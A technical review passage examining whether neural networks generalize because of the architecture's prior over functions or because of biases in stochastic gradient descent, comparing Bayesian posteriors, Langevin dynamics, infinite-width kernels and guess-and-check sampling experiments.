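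The team drew 100 million sets of weights for values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but most random draws gave complex functions.

Complex functions can dominate in this way because there are so many of them. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). When α = 1, all levels of complexity are equally likely. When α = 0.9, a single function of complexity 20 is about 10²⁷ times as likely as one of complexity 120, but the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at σ_w = 1 and one weighted heavily towards complex functions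 at σ_w = 8. A simplicity bias is therefore useful only if it is strong enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

### From random networks to trained ones

When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network, test error rose with the complexity of the target function. On random targets, the network did no better than a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data. A bias toward simple functions in either the architecture's prior or the optimizer would explain this pattern.

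Mingard and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing σ_w. They trained their tanh networks from 1,000 random initializations on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks generalized much worse than the σ_w = 1 networks. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on the most complex ones. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned more complex ones. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also made more errors as σ_w rose.

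However, σ_w sets the scale of the initial weights as well as the prior. Woodworth and colleagues' experiments with ReLU networks suggest that large initial weights can harm generalization even when the prior hardly changes. The drop in accuracy at σ_w = 8 could therefore come partly from a change in how the network trains.

A calculation that uses no trained networks avoids this problem. If a function gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs, it fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, its posterior probability is then roughly proportional to

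P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples about once in 850 tries, so it must be about 850 times as common as the true function in the prior to be equally likely in the posterior. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and used a version of this calculation to predict how complex the learned functions would be. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained with a variant of SGD, for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w. This is good evidence that the prior influences what these small networks learn. But the comparison covers only the complexity of the learned functions, not which functions the networks learned, and it leaves out anything the optimizer does after a network first fits its training data.

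Simplicity bias can also lead a network to the wrong function. Teney and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the sum of several integers, modulo 10, 7 or 4, fell in the lower half of the possible remainders. With a smaller modulus, the correct label alternates more rapidly as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data for all three versions but generalized only on modulo 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations learned all three when the team multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant, and harder versions needed larger constants. Some activations failed even with the best constant, so matching the complexity of the target was not enough.

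In another test, the brightness of an added column of pixels predicted the label of a handwritten digit almost as well as the digit did. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the brightness, while those with an intermediate bias relied more on the digit. Teney and colleagues conclude that a network generalizes well only if the complexity it is biased toward matches the task's. They suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular because many real tasks are simple. Like σ_w, the multiplying constant can also affect how gradient descent trains the network, so these tests do not isolate the prior either.

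Training can reach functions that randomly drawn weights almost never produce. When Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph, the learned function became more complex to fit the image. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer returned the complexity to its low initial level, so it depended on the precise arrangement of the weights and not on their sizes. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a ReLU network on rapidly varying data and then on smoother data. The rapid variations eventually disappeared, which suggests that the final function can be simple even when the starting function is not. But gradient descent also tends to learn slowly varying patterns first, so the experiment does not show whether the architecture or the optimizer removed the rapid variations.

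All three teams accept that the optimizer may add a bias of its own. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that the prior varies over so many orders of magnitude that it is probably the main source of generalization, and that practical training methods usually add a few percentage points of accuracy. Mingard and colleagues likewise distinguish why large networks generalize at all from how to make them generalize better. They expect SGD to matter for the second question, particularly through feature learning. In the 2023 preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues attributed much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases "well beyond just simplicity". In the version published in 2025, they attributed it more specifically to biases from the optimizer.

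## Whether stochastic gradient descent samples like a Bayesian

If SGD found each function with a probability equal to that function's posterior probability, the optimizer would add no bias to the architecture's prior. This could happen in two ways. The noise in SGD could keep the weights moving until the time they had spent in each region of weight space was proportional to that region's posterior probability. Alternatively, gradient descent could move each random starting point to a nearby solution, so that random initialization alone would produce a draw from the posterior. Both ideas lead to exact results, but only under conditions that ordinary networks do not meet. The most detailed experiments, by Mingard and colleagues, directly compare SGD's distribution over functions with the Bayesian posterior and do not depend on either theory.

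### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is a form of noisy gradient descent that samples from a posterior. Let C(θ) be the total training loss plus a penalty on large weights. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the training labels, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, then the posterior density of the weights is proportional to e^(−C). Unlike the posterior defined earlier, this one makes poorly fitting weights unlikely instead of ruling them out.

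Each step follows the gradient and adds independent random noise of the same strength to every weight:

θ ← θ − η∇C(θ) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here η is the step size, ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and T is a constant called the temperature. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from the standard result that the density of θ approaches a multiple of e^(−C/T) with small steps and unlimited time. This density is the posterior when T = 1.

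The case of a single weight θ with C = ½cθ² shows why. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηc, which pulls it towards the minimum, and adds noise with variance 2ηT, which spreads it out. The two effects balance when the variance V of θ satisfies V = (1 − ηc)²V + 2ηT, which gives V ≈ T/c for small η. The density proportional to e^(−C/T) has the same variance.

In this long-run distribution, the prior comes from the weight penalty, not the initialization, whose influence the noise eventually erases. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) gives the exact correspondence for full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. Weight decay of strength γ implies a prior with variance T/γ. Comparisons with random networks use a different prior, the distribution of the starting weights.

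### The size and shape of SGD's noise

SGD is noisy even without added noise, because each mini-batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this noise makes SGD with a constant learning rate resemble a posterior sampler. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic around the minimum. Under these assumptions, the weights settle into a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum.

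If the noise and the curvature of the loss have the same axes, the variance along axis i is

εbᵢ / (2Saᵢ) under SGD, and 1 / (Naᵢ) in the posterior

where ε is the learning rate, S the batch size, N the number of training examples, aᵢ the curvature of the average loss, and bᵢ the variance of the gradient from one example to another. The two match in every direction only if all the bᵢ are equal and ε = 2S/(Nb).

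In practice, the noise tends to be stronger in directions with higher curvature. The following table compares two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 100. Both use the same learning rate, the one that brings SGD closest to the posterior according to Mandt and colleagues' formula.

| Direction | Posterior variance × N | SGD with equal noise | SGD with noise proportional to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
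| Curvature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Curvature 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When the noise is proportional to the curvature, SGD spreads equally far in both directions. Its variance is 50 times too small in the flat direction and twice as large as it should be in the steep one. No single learning rate can correct both errors, and neither can momentum, because it rescales the whole distribution without changing its shape.

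Mandt and colleagues proved that multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of the inverse of the noise covariance would give exact posterior samples under their assumptions. The size of this matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes the correction impractical for large networks. When Langevin dynamics uses mini-batches at a constant step size, the mini-batch noise adds to the intended noise, so the weights spread too widely. Smaller steps reduce this error but slow the exploration of weight space.

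For linear and logistic regression, which have no separate local minima, the observed spread of SGD's weights could come close to the posterior. In a neural network with many minima, the same theory describes how the weights move around one minimum but not how SGD reached it. Mandt and colleagues note that their assumptions often fail in the early search phase, which does much to determine which minimum SGD reaches.

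### Batch size and Bayesian evidence

Smith and Le tried to extend the argument to the choice between minima. Under Langevin dynamics at T = 1, the long-run probability of being near a particular minimum is proportional to the integral of e^(−C) over its surroundings, which they call the evidence for that minimum. Near a minimum with loss C₀ it is approximately proportional to

e^(−C₀) × Π √(λ/λᵢ)

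where the λᵢ are the curvatures of C and λ is the strength of the weight penalty. Halving the curvature in 100 directions multiplies the evidence by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so a broad minimum can be far more probable than a narrow one with the same loss. The evidence also avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness. Rescaling the weights rescales the prior as well, and the ratio λ/λᵢ stays the same.

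Smith and Le derived a noise scale for SGD of roughly εN/B, where ε is the learning rate, N is the training set size and B is the batch size. If the gradient noise were constant and equally strong in all directions, SGD would be Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to this scale. They acknowledged that neither condition holds, but proposed that mini-batch noise has a similar effect and drives SGD away from narrow minima. Too little noise would leave the weights in a narrow minimum and too much would keep them from fitting the data, so there should be a best batch size, proportional to both the learning rate and the training set size.

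Their experiments agreed with this prediction. A network with 800 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, did better on new digits with batches of 30 than with the full dataset. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once the set had about 20,000 examples. These results are good evidence that εN/B measures the noise that matters, but weaker evidence of posterior sampling, because other processes driven by the same noise would follow the same rule. An explicit L2 penalty also removed much of the difference between small and large batches.

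*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still uses this approximation, treating SGD as a sampler from a posterior whose temperature depends on the learning rate and batch size. It assumes that batches are much smaller than the dataset and that the covariance of the gradients changes slowly with the weights.

### Weights that circulate

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, studied SGD whose noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They assumed that SGD reaches a unique steady state and wrote its density as e^(−βΦ), where β decreases with the learning rate and increases with the batch size. They proved that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Otherwise, the places where SGD spends most of its time are not the minima of the loss.

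They measured the noise in convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rank of its covariance matrix was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so there was almost no noise in at least 98% of the directions in weight space. This contradicts the idea that SGD is a random walk that explores every direction. It also violates the full-rank noise covariance assumption that Mandt and colleagues needed.

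Unequal noise can also make the weights circulate. In Langevin dynamics at steady state, any path through weight space is as likely as its reverse. Under SGD, the distribution of weights can stay constant while individual runs drift around closed loops. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on 7 × 7 images of digits for 100,000 epochs and analysed the path of its weights after the first 1,000 epochs. Unlike a random walk, the path contained slow, repeating components and remained correlated over long intervals. Its frequency spectrum had no sharp peaks, so the evidence for loops is indirect.

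This departure from the posterior is hard to attribute to the optimizer alone, because the architecture influences the bias of SGD's noise as well as the prior. According to Chaudhari and Soatto, Φ depends only on the architecture and the dataset, while the learning rate and batch size determine how strongly the noise counteracts it. On MNIST, they measured a higher noise rank for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one.

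Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, kept more of the Bayesian account by adding a correction for how easily SGD can reach different weights. They modelled late training as diffusion through a porous material, where some places are harder to reach than others. For reasonable training settings, they found that the local steady state is effectively a posterior at a changed temperature, adjusted for accessibility. This adjustment comes from the training dynamics, even if the rest of the distribution comes from the posterior.

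### The time that sampling takes

Langevin dynamics samples from the right long-run distribution only if it runs long enough to move between minima. The time to cross a barrier grows roughly exponentially with its height divided by the temperature T. For a barrier of height 10, the exponential factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at T = 1. At T = 0.1 it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

Ordinary gradient descent therefore differs from the low-noise limit of Langevin dynamics run to equilibrium. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of two limits matters. Taking training time to infinity and then the noise to zero gives the low-noise limit of the posterior, in which the weights have had time to visit every minimum. Removing the noise first gives gradient flow, which stays at whichever stationary point it reaches.

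Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think real networks probably don't sample from the posterior, partly because even Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to do so. They also show that gradient descent doesn't reproduce the posterior's distribution around a single minimum. If the starting weights have variance 1 in every direction, then after time t their variance in a direction with curvature h is e^(−2ht). For curvatures of 1 and 2, the ratio of the variances after three units of time is about 400, whereas in the posterior it would be 2.

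They favor a weaker hypothesis, in which the probability that training ends in a given region of low loss is proportional to the region's prior volume, but the distribution within the region can differ from the posterior. If all the weight settings in a region compute nearly the same function, only the probability of the whole region affects generalization. The Langevin argument cannot support this hypothesis, because it requires long exploration for the regions to have the right probabilities.

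Mini-batch noise may not be essential. Mingard and colleagues note that full-batch gradient descent, when it converges, generalizes almost as well as SGD. The difference is small compared with how much worse an unbiased choice among functions that fit the training data would generalize. If trained networks resemble posterior samples, much of the resemblance must therefore come from something other than mini-batch noise.

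### Sampling first and optimizing afterwards

For linear models with random starting weights, gradient descent without noise can sample exactly from the posterior, as Matthews and colleagues (2017) proved. This result is often called "sample, then optimize" and is easy to check in the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and y = 2.

Draw w₁ and w₂ independently from a standard normal distribution and run gradient descent. The weights move parallel to (1, 2) until they reach the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Every point on that line has the form

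(0.4, 0.8) + t(2, −1)/√5

for some number t. Gradient descent never changes the component of the weights along (2, −1), so t keeps the value it had at the start and has a standard normal distribution. For the posterior, restrict the prior density to the same line. This density is proportional to e^(−|w|²/2), and on the line |w|² = 0.8 + t², so t again has a standard normal distribution. The two distributions are identical. The same argument works with any number of weights and examples, as long as the data can be fitted exactly.

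The match depends on the starting weights having equal variances. If w₁ has a standard deviation of 2 and w₂ a standard deviation of 1, the end points of gradient descent are still centred on (0.4, 0.8), while the posterior is centred on (1, 0.5). The prior depends on how widely the starting weights vary, while the result of training depends on how fast each weight moves, so giving each weight a learning rate proportional to its starting variance would make the two distributions agree again.

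The result also requires an output that is linear in the weights, which rules out the u² − v² model.

### Infinitely wide networks

The theorem applies to very wide networks because they behave like linear models under the standard scaling, but it does not in general apply to those networks' posteriors.

The output of a random network with a very wide hidden layer is a sum of many small contributions. By the central limit theorem, its outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, which researchers call the neural-network Gaussian process. Its covariance K(x, x′) depends on the architecture and the variances of the random weights, and can be calculated one layer at a time. Given K, the standard formulas for conditioning a Gaussian give the posterior without sampling any weights.

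Suppose there is one training example, with input x and label y. If f₀ is the output of a random wide network, the function

f(x′) = f₀(x′) + [K(x′, x)/K(x, x)] × (y − f₀(x))

is an exact sample from the posterior. Gradient descent on the squared error gives the same formula with the neural tangent kernel Θ in place of K. K describes how the starting outputs at x and x′ vary together, and Θ describes how much a correction at x changes the output at x′.

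The two kernels usually differ. Suppose a ReLU network has one hidden layer and no biases, x and x′ are perpendicular inputs of length 1, and y = 1. The average prediction at x′ then equals the ratio in the formula, which is 1/π, or 0.32, for the posterior and 1/(2π), or 0.16, for gradient descent on both layers at equal rates. Training the first layer halves the ratio because it doubles Θ(x, x) but adds nothing to Θ(x′, x) for perpendicular inputs. If gradient descent trains only the output layer, Θ equals K and gradient descent samples the posterior exactly.

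Lee and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide neural networks of any depth evolve as linear models under gradient descent* that the outputs of trained wide networks have a Gaussian distribution, but in general it is not the Gaussian-process posterior. Both distributions are easy to calculate at infinite width. In the example, their average predictions have the same sign, so both would usually give the same class label, and classification experiments may not reveal the difference.

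### Comparing the two distributions function by function

Mingard and colleagues measured how often training and the posterior produce the same functions. They told functions apart by the labels each one assigned to a fixed test set, usually of 100 images. With two classes, 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions can fit the training data.

To estimate the optimizer distribution, they trained a network on the same training data from many random starts, between 10,000 and a million in most settings. They usually stopped at the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, discarded runs that never reached it, and counted how often each labelling of the test set appeared. The networks included a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, convolutional networks, and an LSTM, a network for sequences. The tasks were telling odd from even digits in MNIST, separating two groups of clothing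 images in Fashion-MNIST, classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and classifying radar signals from the ionosphere.

They used the neural-network Gaussian process for the posterior. With squared error, they could sample real-valued outputs from it directly and label each one by its sign. Cross-entropy loss, which is more common for classification, required a further approximation called expectation propagation.

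The closest match was between SGD and the posterior for the fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST digits, with a million samples of each. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. Under either method, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability, and each function's probability typically differed between the methods by less than a factor of ten. The average probability of a function was about 10⁻³⁰, so both methods concentrated on the same tiny fraction of the possible functions.

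The match was less complete elsewhere, as these results for the squared error show.

| Network and task | Optimizer | Test error, posterior | Test error, optimizer | Posterior probability on shared functions | Optimizer probability on shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 1.61% | 1.88% | 99.96% | 97.7% |
| LSTM, film reviews | Adadelta | 5.04% | 5.22% | 54.1% | 77.0% |
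| Fully connected, ionosphere | Adam | 5.41% | 4.59% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% random labels | SGD | 5.80% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

The LSTM figures come from only 2,200 training runs, so each method could have missed many of the other's functions by chance. For a convolutional network with max-pooling on Fashion-MNIST, both SGD and the posterior produced the same function more than 99% of the time.

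The row with random labels counts more against the claim that SGD samples like a Bayesian. SGD found nearly all the functions that were probable in the posterior, but three-quarters of its runs ended on functions that never appeared in the posterior samples. Its error was more than twice as high. The match was also weaker with small training sets. With 1,000 digits instead of 10,000, only about 40% of the Adagrad runs ended on functions from the posterior sample.

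Mingard and colleagues attribute both the agreement and its limits to how much the prior varies between functions. If a function occupies a large volume of weight space, training probably reaches it from many starting points. When volumes vary over many orders of magnitude, this relationship can hold even if the optimizer distorts it heavily. The distortions matter more when random labels or too little data reduce the variation. They compare this to a result in evolutionary biology, where mutation tends to reach the most common RNA shapes first. Like their training runs, that process does not need to reach a steady state.

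### What the choice of optimizer changed

The posterior does not depend on the optimizer, so differences between optimizers measure what training adds. Mingard and colleagues call these differences "second order" because they are small compared with the range of probabilities in the posterior. On MNIST, with cross-entropy loss and a batch size of 128, the group found the following test errors.

| Optimizer | Error at first perfect fit | Error after 64 more epochs |
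|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

Adagrad made more than two and a half times as many errors as RMSprop when training first reached a perfect fit. Batch size mattered about as much. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches reduced the error instead. The distribution for RMSprop with batches of 128 closely resembled the one for Adam with batches of 32, so knowing which optimizer was used is not enough to identify its bias.

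The test set contained only 100 images, and Mingard and colleagues caution against concluding that RMSprop is better in general. Even so, the differences matter in practice, because halving a network's error rate is a substantial improvement even if the probability of the best function changes by less than a factor of ten.

### How much the agreement proves

Agreement on a logarithmic scale can hide differences in accuracy. Suppose that one learner misclassifies each image with probability 1% and another with probability 2%, independently for each image. On 100 images, the first gets everything right 37% of the time and the second 13% of the time. These probabilities differ by less than a factor of three, although the second learner makes twice as many errors. On 10,000 images, the learners' probabilities of a perfect score would differ by a factor of about 10⁴⁴, but on a logarithmic scale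 covering all 10³⁰¹⁰ possible labellings, the agreement would look equally good.

The agreement over hundreds of functions also provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Under both methods, errors on different test digits were almost independent, so the probability of a labelling is approximately the product of the probabilities for each image. A few hard digits caused most of the errors. If SGD and the posterior have similar error rates on those digits, they will give similar probabilities to many functions. Other accurate classifiers might also have high error rates on the same digits.

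A comparison by Mingard and colleagues helps rule out the simplest version of this objection. They also drew 10 million samples from the distribution that the neural tangent kernel predicts for infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent. The sampled functions had an average error of 1.69%, close to the posterior's 1.61% and SGD's 1.88%, but they accounted for only 77.5% of the posterior's probability and 65.8% of SGD's. Similar accuracy was therefore not enough to produce the near-complete overlap between SGD and the posterior. Surprisingly, a theory of gradient descent matched SGD less well than a theory of random networks did. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this may be because the gradient descent theory assumes an infinitely small learning rate.

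Expectation propagation tends to underestimate posterior probabilities, so the team rescaled them to sum to 1 where the squared-error results justified it. The correction factor was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM. After such a correction, the results can show that two methods rank functions similarly, but not that they give them the same probabilities. The squared-error comparisons avoid this problem.

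All of the large comparisons replace the finite network's posterior with its infinite-width limit. Under common scalings, very wide networks change their features little during training, so SGD and the posterior are more likely to agree on tasks that such networks can learn with nearly fixed features. The results are therefore weaker evidence about networks that depend heavily on feature learning. Mingard and colleagues can reply that they also tested a seven-input network small enough for direct random sampling. With the cross-entropy loss, SGD gave the most likely functions about twice the probability they had in the sampled posterior, but the two distributions were still strongly correlated.

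Stopping training at the first perfect fit might also have hidden some of the optimizer's bias. The proofs about margins, for example, describe what happens long after that point. Training for another 64 epochs brought the results closer to the posterior on average, which is evidence against this objection over that period, but not over the much longer training in which grokking can occur.

The experiments therefore support the claim that, on these small tasks, the prior largely determines which few functions out of 10³⁰ training is likely to reach. They do not show that SGD samples exactly from the posterior, and Mingard and colleagues do not claim that it does. Averages over functions, such as test error, can still depend heavily on the optimizer.

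### Posteriors of finite networks

Sampling the posterior of a finite network avoids the infinite-width approximation. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) did this with Monte Carlo methods in *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?* and found larger differences from SGD, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge. Predictions averaged over the posterior at T = 1 were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Lowering the temperature below 1, which produces a "cold posterior", improved them. At T = 0.1, for example, sampling from the density e^(−C/T) is equivalent to repeating every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

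If the sampling was accurate, SGD did better than the posterior it was supposed to match. The gap could come from SGD's departure from Bayesian sampling, a poor prior over weights, or a poor model of how the labels arose. It could also come from sampling error, since methods that use mini-batches and finite steps only approximate the posterior.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) reduced this last source of error by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a moving particle and C as the height of the surface beneath it. The method gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps using the full training set, and then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for the finite step size. This takes far too much computation for ordinary training, but it can sample from the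 posterior much more accurately than mini-batch methods.

Their networks did not need a cold posterior to perform well. They attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images, which makes it harder to say how many examples the posterior should count. At T = 1, averaging over the posterior gave better predictions than both standard training and a deep ensemble, which averages several networks trained from different random starts. The comparison with the ensemble is more relevant here, because averaging improves accuracy even if the individual networks are no better.

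These results are evidence that finite networks can generalize well without SGD's particular bias. They also suggest that the two distributions do not match exactly, since the predictions of deep ensembles differed measurably from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On images distributed differently from the training data, such as corrupted photographs, the Bayesian networks generalized surprisingly badly and could do worse than conventionally trained networks. Agreement on ordinary test images therefore need not extend to unfamiliar ones.

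## Guess-and-check experiments

For small training sets, guess and check can sample exactly from the posterior of a finite network. Two groups used it on nearly the same networks and images but reached different conclusions. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks that fit the training data classified new images about as well as networks trained with SGD. A year later, Peleg and Hein found that SGD did much better when it started from suitable weights.

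### The 2023 experiment

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. Their training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept a network only if it classified all the training images correctly. They could also make the same network fit every training image while misclassifying 10,000 test images.

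Randomly sampled networks that fit the training data did much better on new images than linear models did. They also did about as well as networks trained with SGD, but only when the networks being compared had similar training losses.

The raw loss is a poor basis for those comparisons, because scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already fits its data can make the loss arbitrarily small without changing any predictions. For example, multiplying a layer's weights by 10 turns outputs of 3 and 2 into 30 and 20. The predicted class stays the same, but the cross-entropy loss falls because the network is more confident. To prevent this, the team divided each layer's weights by their L2 norm before calculating the loss, for both SGD and guess and check. A low normalized loss means that the network separates the training images by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights.

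The team sorted the networks into bins by normalized loss and compared the two methods within each bin. Chiang, Ni and colleagues explain in *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides about the work, that guess and check mostly finds networks with high normalized losses, and that without the bins SGD would do "much much better". Under both methods, test accuracy was higher in the bins with lower loss, although every network fitted all the training images.

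Comparing networks only within bins of similar loss can hide an advantage of SGD. Suppose that 90% of SGD's networks but only 5% of the random ones fall in a low-loss bin. Suppose also that, under either method, low-loss networks classify 96% of new images correctly and high-loss networks 82%. The methods then tie within each bin, but SGD averages 94.6% overall and guess and check averages 82.7%. If SGD helps by finding networks with wide margins, comparing networks with equal margins removes that help from the result. A tie within bins would still mean that SGD has no advantage beyond the wider margins.

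### Searches without gradients

Guessing was too slow for larger training sets or more classes, so Chiang and colleagues used two methods that improve the weights step by step without calculating gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time and keeps changes that lower the loss. Random greedy search makes random changes to the best weights found so far and keeps those that lower the loss. They tested both methods on ten-class training sets of 100 to 1,000 images and on few-shot learning, in which a network has only a few examples of each class. Test accuracy was again comparable to SGD's. They concluded that the regularizing effect usually credited to the optimizer "does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer".

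These results are evidence that good generalization doesn't require gradients, but they provide little evidence about volume, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. Both searches lower the loss through a series of small changes, so they could share SGD's bias toward solutions that are easy to reach by small steps.

### What the initial weights changed

Peleg and Hein trained LeNets on 16 MNIST images, eight zeros and eight sevens, and tested them on the 2,008 zeros and sevens in the MNIST test set. For each method and each distribution of initial weights, they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 training images correctly. They ran SGD for 60 epochs with batches of two images and a fixed learning rate, without weight decay or data augmentation.

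| Method | Distribution of random weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 83.6% |
| Guess and check | Kaiming | 82.5% |
| SGD | Smaller weights, such as Kaiming | 96.3% |

The third row comes from a separate batch of 500 networks. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, the two methods were nearly equal even without bins. Smaller initial weights cut SGD's error rate from 16.4% to 3.7% and left guess and check's almost unchanged. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern with 4 and 32 training images, with threes and fives, and with two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

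Kaiming initialization, a standard method, gives smaller weights to neurons with more inputs so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. In its usual uniform version, the weights of a neuron with n inputs lie between −√(6/n) and √(6/n). For the full-size LeNet on MNIST, that limit is 0.49 in the first layer and 0.15 in the third. A range of [−1, 1] is therefore 2 to 6.5 times too wide, depending on the layer. These factors multiply across the five layers, making the outputs roughly 1,100 times larger than with Kaiming initialization.

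Outputs that large stall SGD. If the correct class's output exceeds the other class's by m, the cross-entropy loss for the image is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). An image with m = 0.1 has a slope of size 0.48, so SGD keeps increasing m. If the outputs are 1,100 times larger, the same image has m = 110 and a slope of size about 10⁻⁴⁸. SGD still corrects misclassified images, but it practically stops once all 16 are classified correctly, however close some are to the boundary. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by tracking the size of the gradients during training. The first two rows of the table, which nearly tie, therefore compare random networks with networks that SGD had barely started to improve.

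Guess and check has no such problem, because the scale of a layer does not affect the predicted classes. This holds exactly only for networks without bias terms. These LeNets had bias terms, but the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed with scale.

Normalized losses were also a poor basis for comparison. Properly initialized SGD reached much lower losses than guess and check, so there were few networks of each kind to compare in the same bin. To get more overlap, Peleg and Hein trained networks with SGD from Kaiming initialization for only one epoch, which gave normalized losses similar to those of the random networks. SGD's networks were still more accurate within the same bin, so a wider margin, as measured by normalized loss, accounts for only part of SGD's advantage.

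In their most direct test of the optimizer, they started SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had already found. These networks all fitted the training images, so they were samples from the posterior, and their average test accuracy was 82.5%. Further training with SGD raised the average to 95%, and almost every network improved. This result is hard to attribute to the architecture alone, since the networks had the same architecture and fitted the same images before and after the further training. It also implies that networks as good as SGD's fill only a small part of the volume that fits these 16 images, because guess and check would otherwise have found them more often.

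In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training past a perfect fit did not move SGD away from the posterior on average. But SGD matched the posterior less closely when the training set was smaller, so a large departure with only 16 training digits is consistent with that trend.

### Why the normalization matters

Chiang and colleagues also reported that wider networks did better under guess and check, again within bins of normalized loss. According to Peleg and Hein, Chiang and colleagues took this to mean that widening a network increases the volume of its good solutions. But the normalization divides by the L2 norm of each layer, which does not treat wide and narrow networks equally.

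Suppose a layer passes on k signals at their original strength. Its largest singular value is 1 for any k, but its L2 norm is √k. Widening the layer from 4 signals to 16 raises the L2 norm from 2 to 4, so the normalized output halves even though the layer stretches its inputs no more than before. A wide network must therefore have a larger true margin than a narrow one to fall in the same bin. This could make wide networks look better within a bin even if widening did not improve the average network.

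Peleg and Hein instead divided the difference between the two outputs, g(x), by its Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which g can change as the image x changes. At the decision boundary g is zero, so the boundary must be at least |g(x)|/L away from x. For example, if g(x) = 6 and L = 2, no change to the image smaller than 3 can alter the predicted class. Because L is hard to compute exactly, they estimated it with the steepest slope at any training or test image. This estimate may be too low, so dividing by it does not guarantee a minimum distance, but it is more closely related than the size of the weights to the function that the network computes.

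Within a given bin, the accuracy of guess and check rose with width when Peleg and Hein normalized by the weight norm, as Chiang and colleagues had found, but fell with width when they normalized by the Lipschitz estimate. Because the result depended on the normalization, they based their main conclusions on average test accuracy over all networks that fit the training data, which requires no normalization.

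### Wider and deeper networks

To separate the effects of width and depth, they used each method to generate 100 networks that fit each training set, and averaged the results over four choices of training images. The training sets had up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. For the width experiment, they shrank every layer of LeNet. For the depth experiment, they started from a LeNet at one-third of its normal width and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer.

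| Change to LeNet on MNIST | Number of weights | Guess and check | SGD | Chance that a random network fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | 269 to 43,746 | About the same | Improves | About the same |
| Deeper | 198 to 4,753 | Gets worse | About the same on 0 and 7, worse on 3 and 5 | Falls |

Widening the network helped only SGD, which also found larger margins as width increased. CIFAR-10 was a slight exception, because guess and check improved there until LeNet reached one-third of its normal width. The trends for width and depth were similar in a fully connected network, a small ResNet, and LeNets trained on 128 zeros and sevens.

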